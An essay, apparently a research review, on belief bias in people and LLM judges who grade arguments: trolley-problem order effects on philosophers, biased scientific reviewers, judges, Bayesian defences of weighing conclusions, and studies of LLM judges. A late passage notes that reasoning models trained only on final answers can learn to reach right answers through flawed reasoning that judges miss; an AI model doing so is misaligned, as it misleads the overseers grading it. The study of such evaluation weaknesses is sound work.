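Researchers have tested whether moral philosophers, scientists and judges are better than other people at setting their own opinions aside, and only the judges clearly were. An evaluator who can't rely on intelligence or open-mindedness when choosing graders might look to these professions for their training. Moral philosophers are the obvious candidates for grading moral justifications, since they assess arguments for a living and teach students to ask whether a conclusion follows before asking whether it is true. Scientists also have to set their opinions aside when they review papers, as do judges when they apply laws they dislike.

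### Philosophers and the trolley problem

Most of the experiments on moral philosophers use versions of the trolley problem. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. Most people think pushing the man is worse. One possible reason is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.

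Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave such cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people without an advanced degree. People who read Push first tended to condemn both Push and Switch, while those who read Switch first were more willing to accept Switch but still condemned Push. Order presumably has no bearing on whether either act is wrong, but it affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

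The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first, compared with 46 per cent after reading Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of cases to push opinion the same way, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Among those with a doctorate and a background in ethics, they were 62 and 29 per cent. Schwitzgebel thinks that philosophers' skill in such cases may consist largely in finding principles to fit verdicts they have already reached. A grader who does this would accept a justification's premises more readily when they support a verdict the grader likes.

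That second result is uncertain, however. A larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), found no such effect. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine 59 per cent of the time after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second. But the conditions differed from those of the first study, and only 66 philosophers were in a closely comparable group, too few to show whether the original effect was real.

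The effect of order on verdicts did hold up in the 2015 study, which had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two cases from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. Order affected philosophers no less than the other academics, and the sample was large enough that even a small advantage for philosophers on these ratings would very probably have been detected.

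Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 79 per cent preferred the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32 per cent when they were described in terms of people saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. The wording had a slightly larger effect on philosophers, but the difference between the groups was not reliable.

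Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions that might protect philosophers. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order and wording affected them just as much. Nor did it help philosophers if they said they knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect (77 per cent of them), reported a stable opinion beforehand (40 per cent) or claimed expertise on the issues being tested (20 per cent). The professors who specialized in ethics seemed to do worse, as the table shows.

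| Group | Rated both trolley cases the same, Switch first | Rated both trolley cases the same, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics specialists (99) | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers (376) | 42% | 52% |

The difference between the groups was not statistically reliable, and the researchers made many such comparisons, so the table is weak evidence that specialists are worse, and it doesn't suggest that they are better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect order to have little influence on someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem. But an evaluator who needs dozens of graders can't find many such experts.

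### Personality and other kinds of wording

Personality is a more lasting influence on judgment than order of presentation. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) reports that extraverts are more inclined to say that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. The researchers tested people's knowledge of the free will debate instead of relying on job titles, and the link remained among those with proven expertise.

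The link between extraversion and compatibilist intuitions is not strong. Feltz and Cokely (2019), in *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*, pooled the studies on it and found an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2 for cases that arouse strong feelings, such as murder. For cases that arouse little feeling, the effect was about 0.09 and not reliably different from zero. Still, a grader's personality would influence how they judge every justification about responsibility, and rereading the justifications or changing their order would not reveal this.

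Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five effects of wording and presentation on moral philosophers and lay people. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make loud noises to divert a shark from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should do it, with the question mentioning either the five people saved or the fisherman killed. The choice of wording changed lay people's answers but had no significant effect on philosophers' answers. Wording did affect philosophers' answers to a version of the disaster problem. Across all five scenarios, the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers than for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

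Philosophers may therefore have an advantage on some kinds of case, but Horvath and Wiegmann point out that only testing can show which ones. They also cast doubt on a 2013 finding by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich that philosophers judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. The effect did not appear in either group. Some of the evidence against philosophers is therefore less secure than the findings on order and on wording about deaths.

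### The objection that the cases were familiar

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini argues that these experiments are hard to interpret because philosophers already know the cases. A lay person has to form a judgment about the case, whereas someone who has taught the trolley problem for years can recall their usual answer. Recalled answers shouldn't depend on the order of the questions, even if philosophers have no special skill. So if order does affect philosophers' answers, the experimenters need to explain why.

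One explanation is that some of the philosophers had never settled on an answer, or that their answers had always varied. Rini thinks this would do little harm to philosophy as long as philosophers build theories only on judgments they have found to be stable. She also notes that the effects, though large, imply that only somewhere between a quarter and a half of the philosophers changed their answers.

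The 2015 study was partly a response to this objection, so it included questions about familiarity and stability. Philosophers who reported a stable opinion were as easily influenced as the others. That counts against Rini's explanation, but not decisively, because people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable, or may call an opinion stable if it just hasn't changed much.

The objection matters less for grading than for philosophy. People ask chatbots about their own situations, such as whether to report a friend's small fraud, and a philosopher would have no remembered answer to most of these questions. On familiar questions, a remembered answer creates another risk. Many moral philosophers have a settled opinion on Singer's argument about aid, and the strength of a person's opinion is the best predictor of how much they favour arguments for their own side. A philosopher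 whose verdict never changes could therefore be worse at grading opposing arguments than one who is still undecided.

### Skill with arguments

None of these studies had philosophers rate an argument whose conclusion they rejected. The researchers measured whether verdicts on cases shift for bad reasons, not how well philosophers judge someone else's argument for a verdict. A philosopher might be unsure about Switch and still notice that a justification for pulling the switch is invalid. A direct test would give the same justifications, some with a deliberate flaw, to philosophers on both sides of an issue and to other graders, then compare how well each group found the flaws and how much their marks depended on agreeing with the conclusion. Without such a test, the evidence for using philosophers as graders is indirect.

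Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 finding by Deanna Kuhn that philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. They also cite a 2010 study in which philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. But in the syllogism experiments, people who did better on that test lost more of their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones when they believed the conclusion. So philosophers might be good at finding flaws in general and still miss more of them in arguments for their own views.

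Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes strong from weak moral expertise in *How moral philosophers can help society*. A strong moral expert knows which moral position is correct and draws true conclusions from it. A weak moral expert knows several positions that might be correct and can reliably work out what follows from each. Mintz-Woo compares this to the difference between giving sound arguments and giving valid ones, where "valid" includes good inductive reasoning. He claims only weak expertise for moral philosophers, because they disagree widely about which theory is right and there is no reliable way to tell which of them are correct.

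On this view, the order effects are not very damaging. Mintz-Woo accepts that philosophers have biases, even in their own areas, but thinks these mostly affect their substantive judgments rather than their ability to draw or check inferences. He cites a 2025 study by Prinzing and Vazquez, which found that studying philosophy predicts stronger reasoning skills. Earlier evidence could not show whether philosophy improves reasoning or attracts people who already reason well. Mintz-Woo says the distinction doesn't matter for his purpose, and it matters little to someone hiring graders either.

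*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. Most believed that philosophers are better than non-philosophers at both analysing and judging moral questions, though they agreed more widely about analysis. These are people's opinions of their own profession, so they are weak evidence of how well philosophers perform.

Weak expertise would help a grader in at least two ways. A philosopher who knows the main moral theories can recognize when a justification misapplies one of them, for instance by describing utilitarians as opposed to all lying. They can also supply a reasonable missing premise for an argument they dislike, because they have probably read a better version of it.

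However, Mintz-Woo's distinction doesn't show that philosophers use this skill evenly. Studying logic did not seem to protect people from bias when they judged syllogisms about abortion. Professional philosophers have far more practice, but these experiments didn't measure whether they check an inference just as carefully when they like its conclusion.

### Reviewers who rated the method by its result

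Michael Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977) tested scientists on a task closer to grading. He sent 75 journal reviewers a manuscript about whether rewarding people reduces their interest in an activity. Every copy described the same procedure, but the results varied. Some copies had results that fitted the behaviourist views common among the journal's reviewers, some had results that contradicted those views, some had mixed results, and some reported no results.

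Reviewers rated the method much higher when the results suited their presumed views, although the method was identical. They also agreed poorly with one another. About 70 per cent of the reviewers given unfavourable results pointed out a small, unintended mistake in the manuscript, compared with about a quarter of those given favourable results. The groups were small, so these figures are rough, but they fit the idea that people search harder for flaws when they dislike a conclusion.

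Koehler's 1993 study included experts on both sides of the debate over extrasensory perception, parapsychologists and sceptics. They judged invented studies of the subject, and each group gave higher marks to studies that supported its own view. Koehler argued that some of this can be rational, since a surprising result may be a reason to suspect the method. That defence works less well for Mahoney's reviewers when they missed a mistake, because the mistake was there whatever the results were.

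Both experiments suggest that training in research methods doesn't stop people from rating a method by its results, even though scientists know they should assess the two separately. In Koehler's study, though, the effect was smaller on narrow questions.

### Judges deciding legal questions

Judges are the most encouraging example. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016) asked 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to interpret laws. In one problem, participants had to decide whether people who left reusable water containers in a desert nature reserve had broken a littering ban. Some participants read that the water was for migrants crossing the border illegally, and others that it was for workers building a fence to keep migrants out. The law and the containers were the same, so the answer shouldn't have depended on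 who would drink the water.

Members of the public tended to answer in line with their cultural and political values, but judges and lawyers did not. Law students were almost as biased as the public, which suggests that the protection comes from professional experience rather than a year or two of classes. But the researchers compared different people at one time, and those who stay in the profession may differ from those who leave.

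When Kahan and colleagues asked the judges about climate change and legalizing marijuana, the judges divided along much the same lines as the public, so their training seems to have protected them only when they were reasoning about law. Other research suggests that the protection is limited even there. In *Heart Versus Head*, Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie (2015) tested more than 1,800 judges and found that their feelings about the people in a case influenced how they decided legal questions, so judges may find it easier to ignore politics than sympathy.

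Participants in Kahan and colleagues' study also decided cases rather than grading anyone's reasoning. A judge who reaches the same decision whichever side benefits might still rate a lawyer's brief more highly when it argues for the side the judge favours.

### When training protected people

These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but some differences between the tasks probably matter. The judges answered a narrow question under shared professional rules, which make clear that a litigant's politics are irrelevant. Philosophers faced with a trolley case have no agreed rule to apply, and they can't easily notice that the previous case has influenced them. Knowing what to ignore is not enough, though, because Mahoney's reviewers surely knew that results shouldn't affect their rating of a method. They were also giving a general rating, with no fixed standard for a good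 method.

Feedback may be another part of the explanation. A higher court can overturn a judge's decision, and judges have to give reasons that other lawyers will examine. Critics of philosophical expertise argue that philosophers get no comparable correction for their verdicts on cases, since nobody can show them that they were wrong about Switch. Experience without good feedback may not help much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which wording influenced intelligence analysts more than college students, and they suggest that feedback-based training would work better than telling people to reflect.

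Philosophers get feedback on their inferences, since a colleague or reviewer can often produce a counterexample to a faulty step, and the author usually has to concede the point. So if training protects philosophers from these biases at all, it is most likely to help when they judge whether a conclusion follows or identify a missing premise. It is less likely to help when they give an overall mark or decide whether a disputed moral premise is acceptable.

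The judges also had an easier distraction to set aside, because they could ignore who the water was for and still have everything they needed to interpret the law. A philosopher deciding whether a premise is acceptable can't ignore the argument's conclusion so easily, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must also reject a premise.

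## When the conclusion may rightly count

Psychologists usually treat it as an error when a person's opinion of a conclusion affects how they judge the argument for it. This is too strict for judgments of soundness. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so a reader who doubts the verdict on phones must doubt at least as much that the phone argument is sound, even before checking it.

### Two fair graders who disagree

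Suppose two graders are equally good at checking arguments for flaws. Each has a 90 per cent chance of finding no flaw in a sound argument, since even careful readers sometimes object to something that is fine, and a 30 per cent chance of finding no flaw in an unsound one, since some flaws are easy to miss. The sympathetic grader finds the verdict plausible and starts with a probability of 0.40 that the argument is sound. The opposed grader thinks the verdict is probably false and starts at 0.08.

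Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability each grader should reach. If p is the starting probability:

P(sound, given that the grader finds no flaw) = 0.9p / [0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)]

| Grader | Before checking | After finding no flaw | After finding a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Opposed | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

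If neither finds a flaw, the gap between the graders widens from 32 points to 46, although they read the same argument equally well. Finding no flaw is three times as likely when an argument is sound as when it isn't, so it triples both graders' odds that the argument is sound. An evaluator who saw only the final figures could easily mistake the whole gap for myside bias.

A grader who opposes the verdict still has to take the argument seriously. Suppose the grader initially gives the verdict a 10 per cent chance of being true, made up of 8 per cent for the argument being sound and 2 per cent for the verdict being true even though the argument fails. After finding no flaw, the grader should raise the verdict's chance to about 22 per cent rather than leave it at 10.

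More checks would bring the two graders closer. If four people with the same accuracy each checked the argument independently and found no flaw, the sympathetic grader should reach 0.98 and the opposed grader 0.88. One person who rereads the argument four times doesn't provide four independent checks, because they would probably miss the same flaw each time.

### The case for using the conclusion

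The philosopher G. E. Moore is the best-known defender of reasoning backwards from a conclusion. Sceptics had argued from general principles that nobody can know that ordinary objects exist. Moore replied that he was more certain that he knew his pencil existed than he was of the sceptics' principles, so at least one of the principles had to be false. If the original argument is "A and B, therefore C", Moore's reversal is "C is false, therefore A or B is false". If one argument is valid, so is the other, so logic can't decide between them. The choice depends on whether one is more certain that the premises are true or that the conclusion is false.

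The reversal is common in ethics. If someone cleverly argues that torturing a prisoner for fun is permissible, a listener who can't find the mistake should still think there is one. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* makes a similar point about Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. Zeno's contemporaries were justified in rejecting them, even though they almost certainly lacked the mathematics to say what was wrong. But the reversal is much less convincing against the phone argument, because few people are as sure that replacing a phone is fine as they are that torture is wrong, and many would like replacing a phone to be fine.

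Kelly thinks people usually aren't entitled to reject an argument just because they disbelieve its conclusion. He imagines Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, who is convinced that people don't have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. If disbelief makes Cebes look harder for a flaw than he otherwise would, and he discovers that Socrates has used a word in two senses, he is entitled to reject the argument. The flaw is as good a reason as it would be if a believer in immortality had found it. An evaluator should likewise judge a specific objection from a grader who disagrees with the conclusion on its merits, whatever prompted the grader to look for it.

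Koehler defended the scientists who gave higher marks to research that agreed with their beliefs. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, explains the defence in terms of Bayes' theorem. People who start with different probabilities for a hypothesis can defend different conclusions if they soundly assess how much the evidence bears on it and correctly combine that assessment with their starting probabilities.

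Hahn and Harris (2014) go further and argue that people may reasonably give the same evidence different weights. We learn many facts from other people's reports, and a surprising report is a reason to trust its source less. Someone will probably believe a stranger who says the trains are late, but doubt one who says the trains are running on coffee. Because what counts as surprising depends on what a person already believes, Hahn and Harris question the "neutral evidence principle", which holds that evidence should have the same weight whatever one's prior beliefs.

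This matters for grading because a language model's justification often includes facts that the grader can't check, such as the number of lives that mosquito nets save. A grader who knows that models sometimes invent figures can reasonably be more suspicious of a surprising one. Hahn and Harris accept that such reasoning sometimes goes badly wrong. In a computer simulation by the philosopher Erik Olsson, agents judged one another's reliability partly by what they reported. Most converged on the truth, but some came to believe something false and distrusted everyone who disagreed. Hahn and Harris care about accuracy on average, so they don't see this as a decisive objection. But if an evaluator has only three or four graders, one who reasons this badly could seriously distort the results.

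People can see the same evidence and move further apart without making a mistake. Jern (2014) gives the example of two doctors who suspect different diseases and each become more confident in their own diagnosis after learning that the patient has high cholesterol. If they agreed on how likely high cholesterol is with each disease, they would both move in the same direction under Bayes' theorem. They must therefore disagree about something else that affects what the test result means.

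In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) use a Bayesian account to argue that traditional fallacies, such as arguing from ignorance, can be strong or weak depending on their content. For example, "Nobody has found that this medicine causes harm, so it is safe" is a good argument if many large trials have looked for harm, but a poor one if nobody has looked. The form is the same, so a grader needs to know something about medicine to tell the good argument from the poor one. Hahn and Oaksford think this can show that finding an argument convincing need not be a matter of arbitrary preference.

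In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues apply similar ideas to arguments with an "if" premise. In the usual experiments, participants have to treat the premises as certain. Cruz and colleagues instead examined whether people's inferences were coherent, meaning consistent with the rules of probability, when the premises were uncertain.

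Suppose a grader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the money for a new phone could spare a stranger severe suffering, and that if it could, there is a 30 per cent chance that buying the phone is wrong. The lowest probability the grader can coherently give to the purchase being wrong is the product of these, 24 per cent. The highest is 44 per cent, because there is a 20 per cent chance that the money could not help, and the purchase might then be wrong for some other reason. A grader who says 30 per cent has doubted the conclusion of a valid argument without showing bias, but one who says 15 per cent is underconfident.

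For most of the argument forms Cruz and colleagues tested, people were coherent more often than chance, whether or not they found the premises believable. When people were incoherent, they were most often underconfident in arguments with unbelievable premises. Some, but not all, of what psychologists call belief bias may therefore be reasonable doubt about premises. The experiment varied how believable the premises were, so it is less informative about a grader who accepts the premises and dislikes only the verdict.

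### Where the defence runs out

None of these arguments justifies calling a valid argument invalid because its conclusion seems false. Validity doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true, so graders who disagree about a verdict should start out equally confident that the argument for it is valid. Suppose half the arguments in a batch are valid and the graders have the same accuracy as before. Two graders who disagree about the verdict should both start with 0.50 confidence that the argument is valid and, if neither finds a flaw, both end at 0.75, so the agreement effect should be zero.

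In ordinary life, a Bayesian may be right to treat a believable conclusion as weak evidence of validity, because people probably offer valid arguments for true conclusions more often than for false ones. This reasoning doesn't excuse the participants in the 1983 experiments, where believable and unbelievable conclusions came with valid arguments equally often. It would also be a poor rule for grading. A grader who can check the inference gains little from guessing by the conclusion, and would give undeserved credit to weak arguments for popular verdicts.

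A second objection is that people should count their prior opinion only once. MacCoun stresses that the Bayesian defence allows people to start from different probabilities, but much of the research he reviews suggests that bias also affects how they assess the evidence. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, 24 students who favoured capital punishment and 24 who opposed it read two invented studies, one suggesting that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Both groups preferred the study that supported their view, whichever research method it used, and then became more extreme.

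Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that the students trusted the study that agreed with their views more, since someone with good reason to expect a result can reasonably be more impressed by a study that finds it. They objected to the students then using the study to strengthen the belief that had made them trust it. This counts the belief twice, first as a reason to rate the study highly and then, through the rating, as further support for itself.

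The same mistake can make someone immune to arguments. Suppose a person gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true and hears four independent reasons for it, each twice as likely to be true if the claim is true as if it is false. They should end up at about 64 per cent. If they dismiss each reason because the claim is improbable, they will stay at 10 per cent however many they hear.

Kelly adds that discounting unwelcome evidence makes beliefs depend on the order in which evidence happens to arrive. He imagines someone with no opinion who consults two equally reliable authorities who disagree. If this person forms an opinion after the first meeting and dismisses whatever conflicts with it, they will agree with whichever authority they happened to visit first. Similarly, a grader with no view about phones might favour whichever justification they read first.

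The third objection concerns the extra scrutiny that people in experiments give to unwelcome arguments. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) attributes to Kelly the view that this habit is practically rational. Kelly thinks how long to spend on an argument is a practical question, which may depend on whether one has a flight to catch. He also points out that scientists work harder to explain anomalies than to find new explanations for results their theory already explains. But he concedes that people who know about the habit should be less confident in the beliefs it tends to protect, because they have probably collected more objections to one side than the other.

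The calculation for the two graders assumed that both would miss the flaws in an unsound argument 30 per cent of the time. To see how large this correction might be, suppose instead that the sympathetic grader reads casually and misses them 60 per cent of the time, while the opposed grader reads closely and misses them only 10 per cent of the time. If neither finds a flaw, the sympathetic grader's confidence that the argument is sound should rise only from 0.40 to 0.50, and the opposed grader's from 0.08 to 0.44. The opposed grader should be much more impressed than under the original assumption, because the argument has survived a harder test.

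Unequal scrutiny would therefore do little harm if people took into account how closely they had examined each argument. They may not do this well, particularly when they skim an argument they agree with and barely notice doing so. A grader also has a practical reason for equal scrutiny that Kelly's private thinker lacks, because marks must be comparable across justifications.

### What each grading target permits

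When an evaluation measures validity, the grader should ignore whether the verdict is true unless the grader is sure of the premises for independent reasons. The argument that would make dentists cruel, for example, must be invalid, because its premises are plainly true and its conclusion is false. Few contested moral arguments have premises that secure. A grader who suspects an invalid step should be able to describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

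A grader measuring support should take the premises as given and ask how much they raise the probability of the verdict, whatever that probability was beforehand. "How convincing is this argument?" is a poor question for this because people may answer with their final confidence in the verdict, which can differ widely even between people who agree on how strong the argument is.

Graders can still have good reasons to disagree about how well evidence supports a conclusion. Kelly gives the example of a state with capital punishment that has a lower murder rate than a neighbouring state without it. Someone who believes in deterrence may accept it as the explanation, while a doubter looks for another one. If the doubter finds a plausible alternative, such as a difference in wealth, the figures support deterrence less strongly for the doubter than for the believer, who hasn't thought of it.

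Moral arguments can work in the same way. Suppose a model argues that buying luxuries must be wrong because people feel guilty afterwards. A grader who rejects the conclusion may realize that the guilt could come from a strict upbringing, and give the argument a lower mark. This is a legitimate use of background knowledge, and a grader who accepts the conclusion should also lower their mark once they hear this explanation. If their marks still differ after both know the same alternative explanations, the difference is more likely to reflect bias.

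If the target is soundness, the grader has to use the verdict. The opposed grader who ends at 0.21 is consistent, but if the argument is valid, they should be able to name a premise they doubt.

Pass-or-fail marks involve another judgment. MacCoun gives a formula from decision theory for the lowest probability at which to accept a claim:

p* = u(FP) / [u(FN) + u(FP)]

Here u(FP) is how bad it is to accept a false claim, and u(FN) is how bad it is to reject a true one. If the two errors are equally bad, p* is 0.5, and the sympathetic grader in the example passes the argument while the opposed grader fails it. If wrongly passing an argument is four times as bad as wrongly failing one, p* is 0.8 and both graders fail the argument. MacCoun accepts that people may reasonably use different standards when one error is more serious, but says this can't excuse different readings of the evidence. The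 evaluator can remove disagreement over standards by setting one threshold for all graders.

Even when graders share a common threshold, their opinions of the verdict still affect their estimates of soundness. An evaluator who wants to score justifications separately from verdicts therefore can't use soundness as the target, even if every grader reasons perfectly.

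## Whether language models used as graders share the bias

An evaluator with thousands of justifications to score will probably use an LLM judge for most of them. A language model doesn't get tired, but it learned from text written by people, so it may have picked up their habits of judgment. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta et al., 2022) first reported that models, like people, reason less logically when a problem's content conflicts with what they know about the world.

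### Syllogisms

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms in December 2025. The models ranged from very small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have since surpassed all of them. Twelve of the 14 were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points. It was about 47 points for a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and about 1 point for the strongest models.

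These gaps probably overstate the effect of belief. Poddar and colleagues replaced the ordinary words in half of the syllogisms with nonsense such as "blargs" and "zimons" and counted the resulting conclusions as unbelievable, which brought the unbelievable conclusions to 122 of 160. Judging by their totals, the problems without a conflict included 64 invalid arguments and only 18 valid ones, while those with a conflict included 20 invalid and 58 valid. A model that always answered "invalid" would therefore be right on 78 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the second, a gap of 52 points, even though the conclusions had no influence on its answers.

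The table shows how much this matters for five of the models. The last column gives the gap expected if each model accepted valid and invalid arguments at its overall rates, whatever the conclusion.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Measured gap (points) | Expected gap without belief bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% | 47 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 9% | 32 | 23 |
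| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 9% | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −14 | −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B has the largest gap mainly because it called nearly everything invalid. Believable conclusions probably did help Gemma 3 27B, although it seems to have the opposite of belief bias. It accepted so many arguments that one would expect an even more negative gap. Across all 14 models, the expected gap averages about 7 points, which leaves about 4 points attributable to belief.

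Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoided this problem by comparing true and false conclusions separately among valid and invalid arguments, so that a general tendency to say "invalid" cancels out. They found that the truth of the conclusion affected judgments of validity in Qwen and Gemma models. When Qwen3-14B answered without reasoning first, it accepted 97 per cent of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61 per cent of those with false conclusions, such as "some dogs are cats". For invalid arguments, the figures were 9 and 3 per cent.

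The simple formulas from signal detection theory give this model a d′ of about 3.3 for true conclusions and 2.2 for false ones. Its criterion shifted by about 1.1, from −0.3 to 0.8, more than the 0.68 that Rotello and Heit found in people. The model also discriminated better when the conclusion was true, whereas people tend to discriminate less well when they believe the conclusion. These figures come from one model and a few hundred arguments, but they suggest that a correction based on human graders might not suit an LLM judge.

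Letting the models reason step by step before answering removed most of the effect. It fell from 0.21 to 0.01 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.35 to 0.10 for Qwen2.5-32B, on a scale from 0 (plausibility has no influence) to 1 (plausibility decides everything). Poddar and colleagues, however, found that asking for step-by-step thinking made little difference, perhaps because their prompt also told the model to reply with exactly one word.

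### How validity and plausibility overlap inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the effect inside the models. As a model processes text, it represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. The team took the average point for arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for arguments it called invalid, which gave a direction in the space that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model called true or false.

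The directions for validity and plausibility were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.53 and 0.64 in the two main models. By comparison, the similarity between the validity direction and a direction for whether one term is a broader category than another was only 0.10 to 0.13. Models in which the validity and plausibility directions were more similar also showed larger effects of content on their answers.

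Some of this similarity may come from the method. A biased model labels more arguments valid when their conclusions are true, so its "valid" group will contain more true conclusions. The direction for validity will then partly reflect truth, even if the model represents the two separately.

A second experiment is harder to explain in this way. When the researchers added the plausibility direction to a model's internal state, the model's judgments of validity changed, even though that direction came from a different task without arguments. Adding the validity direction likewise changed which statements the model called true. So these models seem to use something like one signal for both validity and truth, at least when they answer immediately.

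A related bias appears when a model has to revise a conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) is a benchmark of reasoning with rules that allow exceptions, in which new information may conflict with the model's earlier conclusions. It reports confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, the only model for which the researchers turned it on.

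### Contested claims

Many moral verdicts are controversial. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) studied how models judge questions on which people disagree. Its No-Consensus Benchmark has about 900 questions from ten datasets, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, social norms and matters of taste. Each question has two defensible answers. One moral dilemma asks whether a patient should undergo a procedure that will paralyse them but save four others from paralysis.

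The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three smaller open models, all now old. They first asked each model for its own answer, with the option of calling the question debatable. The model then wrote a defence of each side in at most 100 words, and another copy of it acted as the judge. As a pairwise judge, the copy saw both defences and chose the better one or declared a tie. As a pointwise judge, it scored each separately from 0 to 10.

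The models were often neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but all of them took sides more often as pairwise judges. This doesn't quite show that the judges favoured arguments for verdicts they accepted, because a model may write a better defence of the side it favours, and a fair judge would then prefer that defence. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed defences whose quality they knew in advance.

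The pointwise judges gave a different result on some topics. They often gave equal scores to opposite answers when both were well argued. On moral dilemmas, some models were less neutral as judges than when answering directly, and others were more neutral. Radharapu and colleagues' reading of the transcripts suggests that the scores depended more on reasoning and presentation than on which side an answer took. This is encouraging for schemes that score one justification at a time. But a judge that gives nearly every fluent answer 8 out of 10 will also produce many ties without being especially fair.

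In another experiment, two copies of a model debated a question for three rounds and a third judged the debate. When the researchers changed which models debated, each judge's behaviour changed little. They conclude that judges keep their initial stance however persuasive the debaters are. Their main evidence is that each judge's rate of ties barely changed, but that rate measures how often the judge took a side, not whether it was always the same side.

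Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, found models much easier to sway. When the prompt contained an argument for or against a political position, the models' own answers shifted substantially towards the argument's side, and how often they shifted depended on the argument's strength. The two findings are compatible, because Kaur's models were given an argument for one side, while the debate judges were given arguments for both. A pointwise judge is also given only one side, so it may start to accept a verdict while reading the justification for it. That would raise its marks for both sides and make any difference between them look smaller.

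Using several LLM judges may not help much if they make the same mistakes. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared models with trained annotators as judges of legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with one another far more than with the annotators. They also overrated the hardest step, proportionality, which asks whether a restriction on a right goes further than its purpose justifies. Weighing competing considerations is also a large part of moral reasoning, so a panel of models could agree closely about a moral justification and still be wrong.

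### Bad reasoning for a right answer

Belief bias does the most harm to a grading scheme when the verdict is right but the reasoning is bad. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) also treats this as the critical case. Developers typically train reasoning models on whether the final answer is correct, without checking the steps, so a model can learn to reach right answers through flawed reasoning. A judge then has to find the flaws without a wrong answer to signal them.

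Researchers call the tendency to miss such flaws fallacy oversight. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) includes a test for it with 500 questions in mathematics and science. Each question comes with two answers that both reach the correct result, one clearer than the other. The researchers break the reasoning in the clearer answer but keep its result, then count how often the judge fails to switch to the other answer.

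They gave this and other tests of bias to seven LLM judges, five of them from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Overall, the 2026 LLM judges were less biased than the decision models and hardly ever changed their choice when the two answers swapped places. However, the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge.

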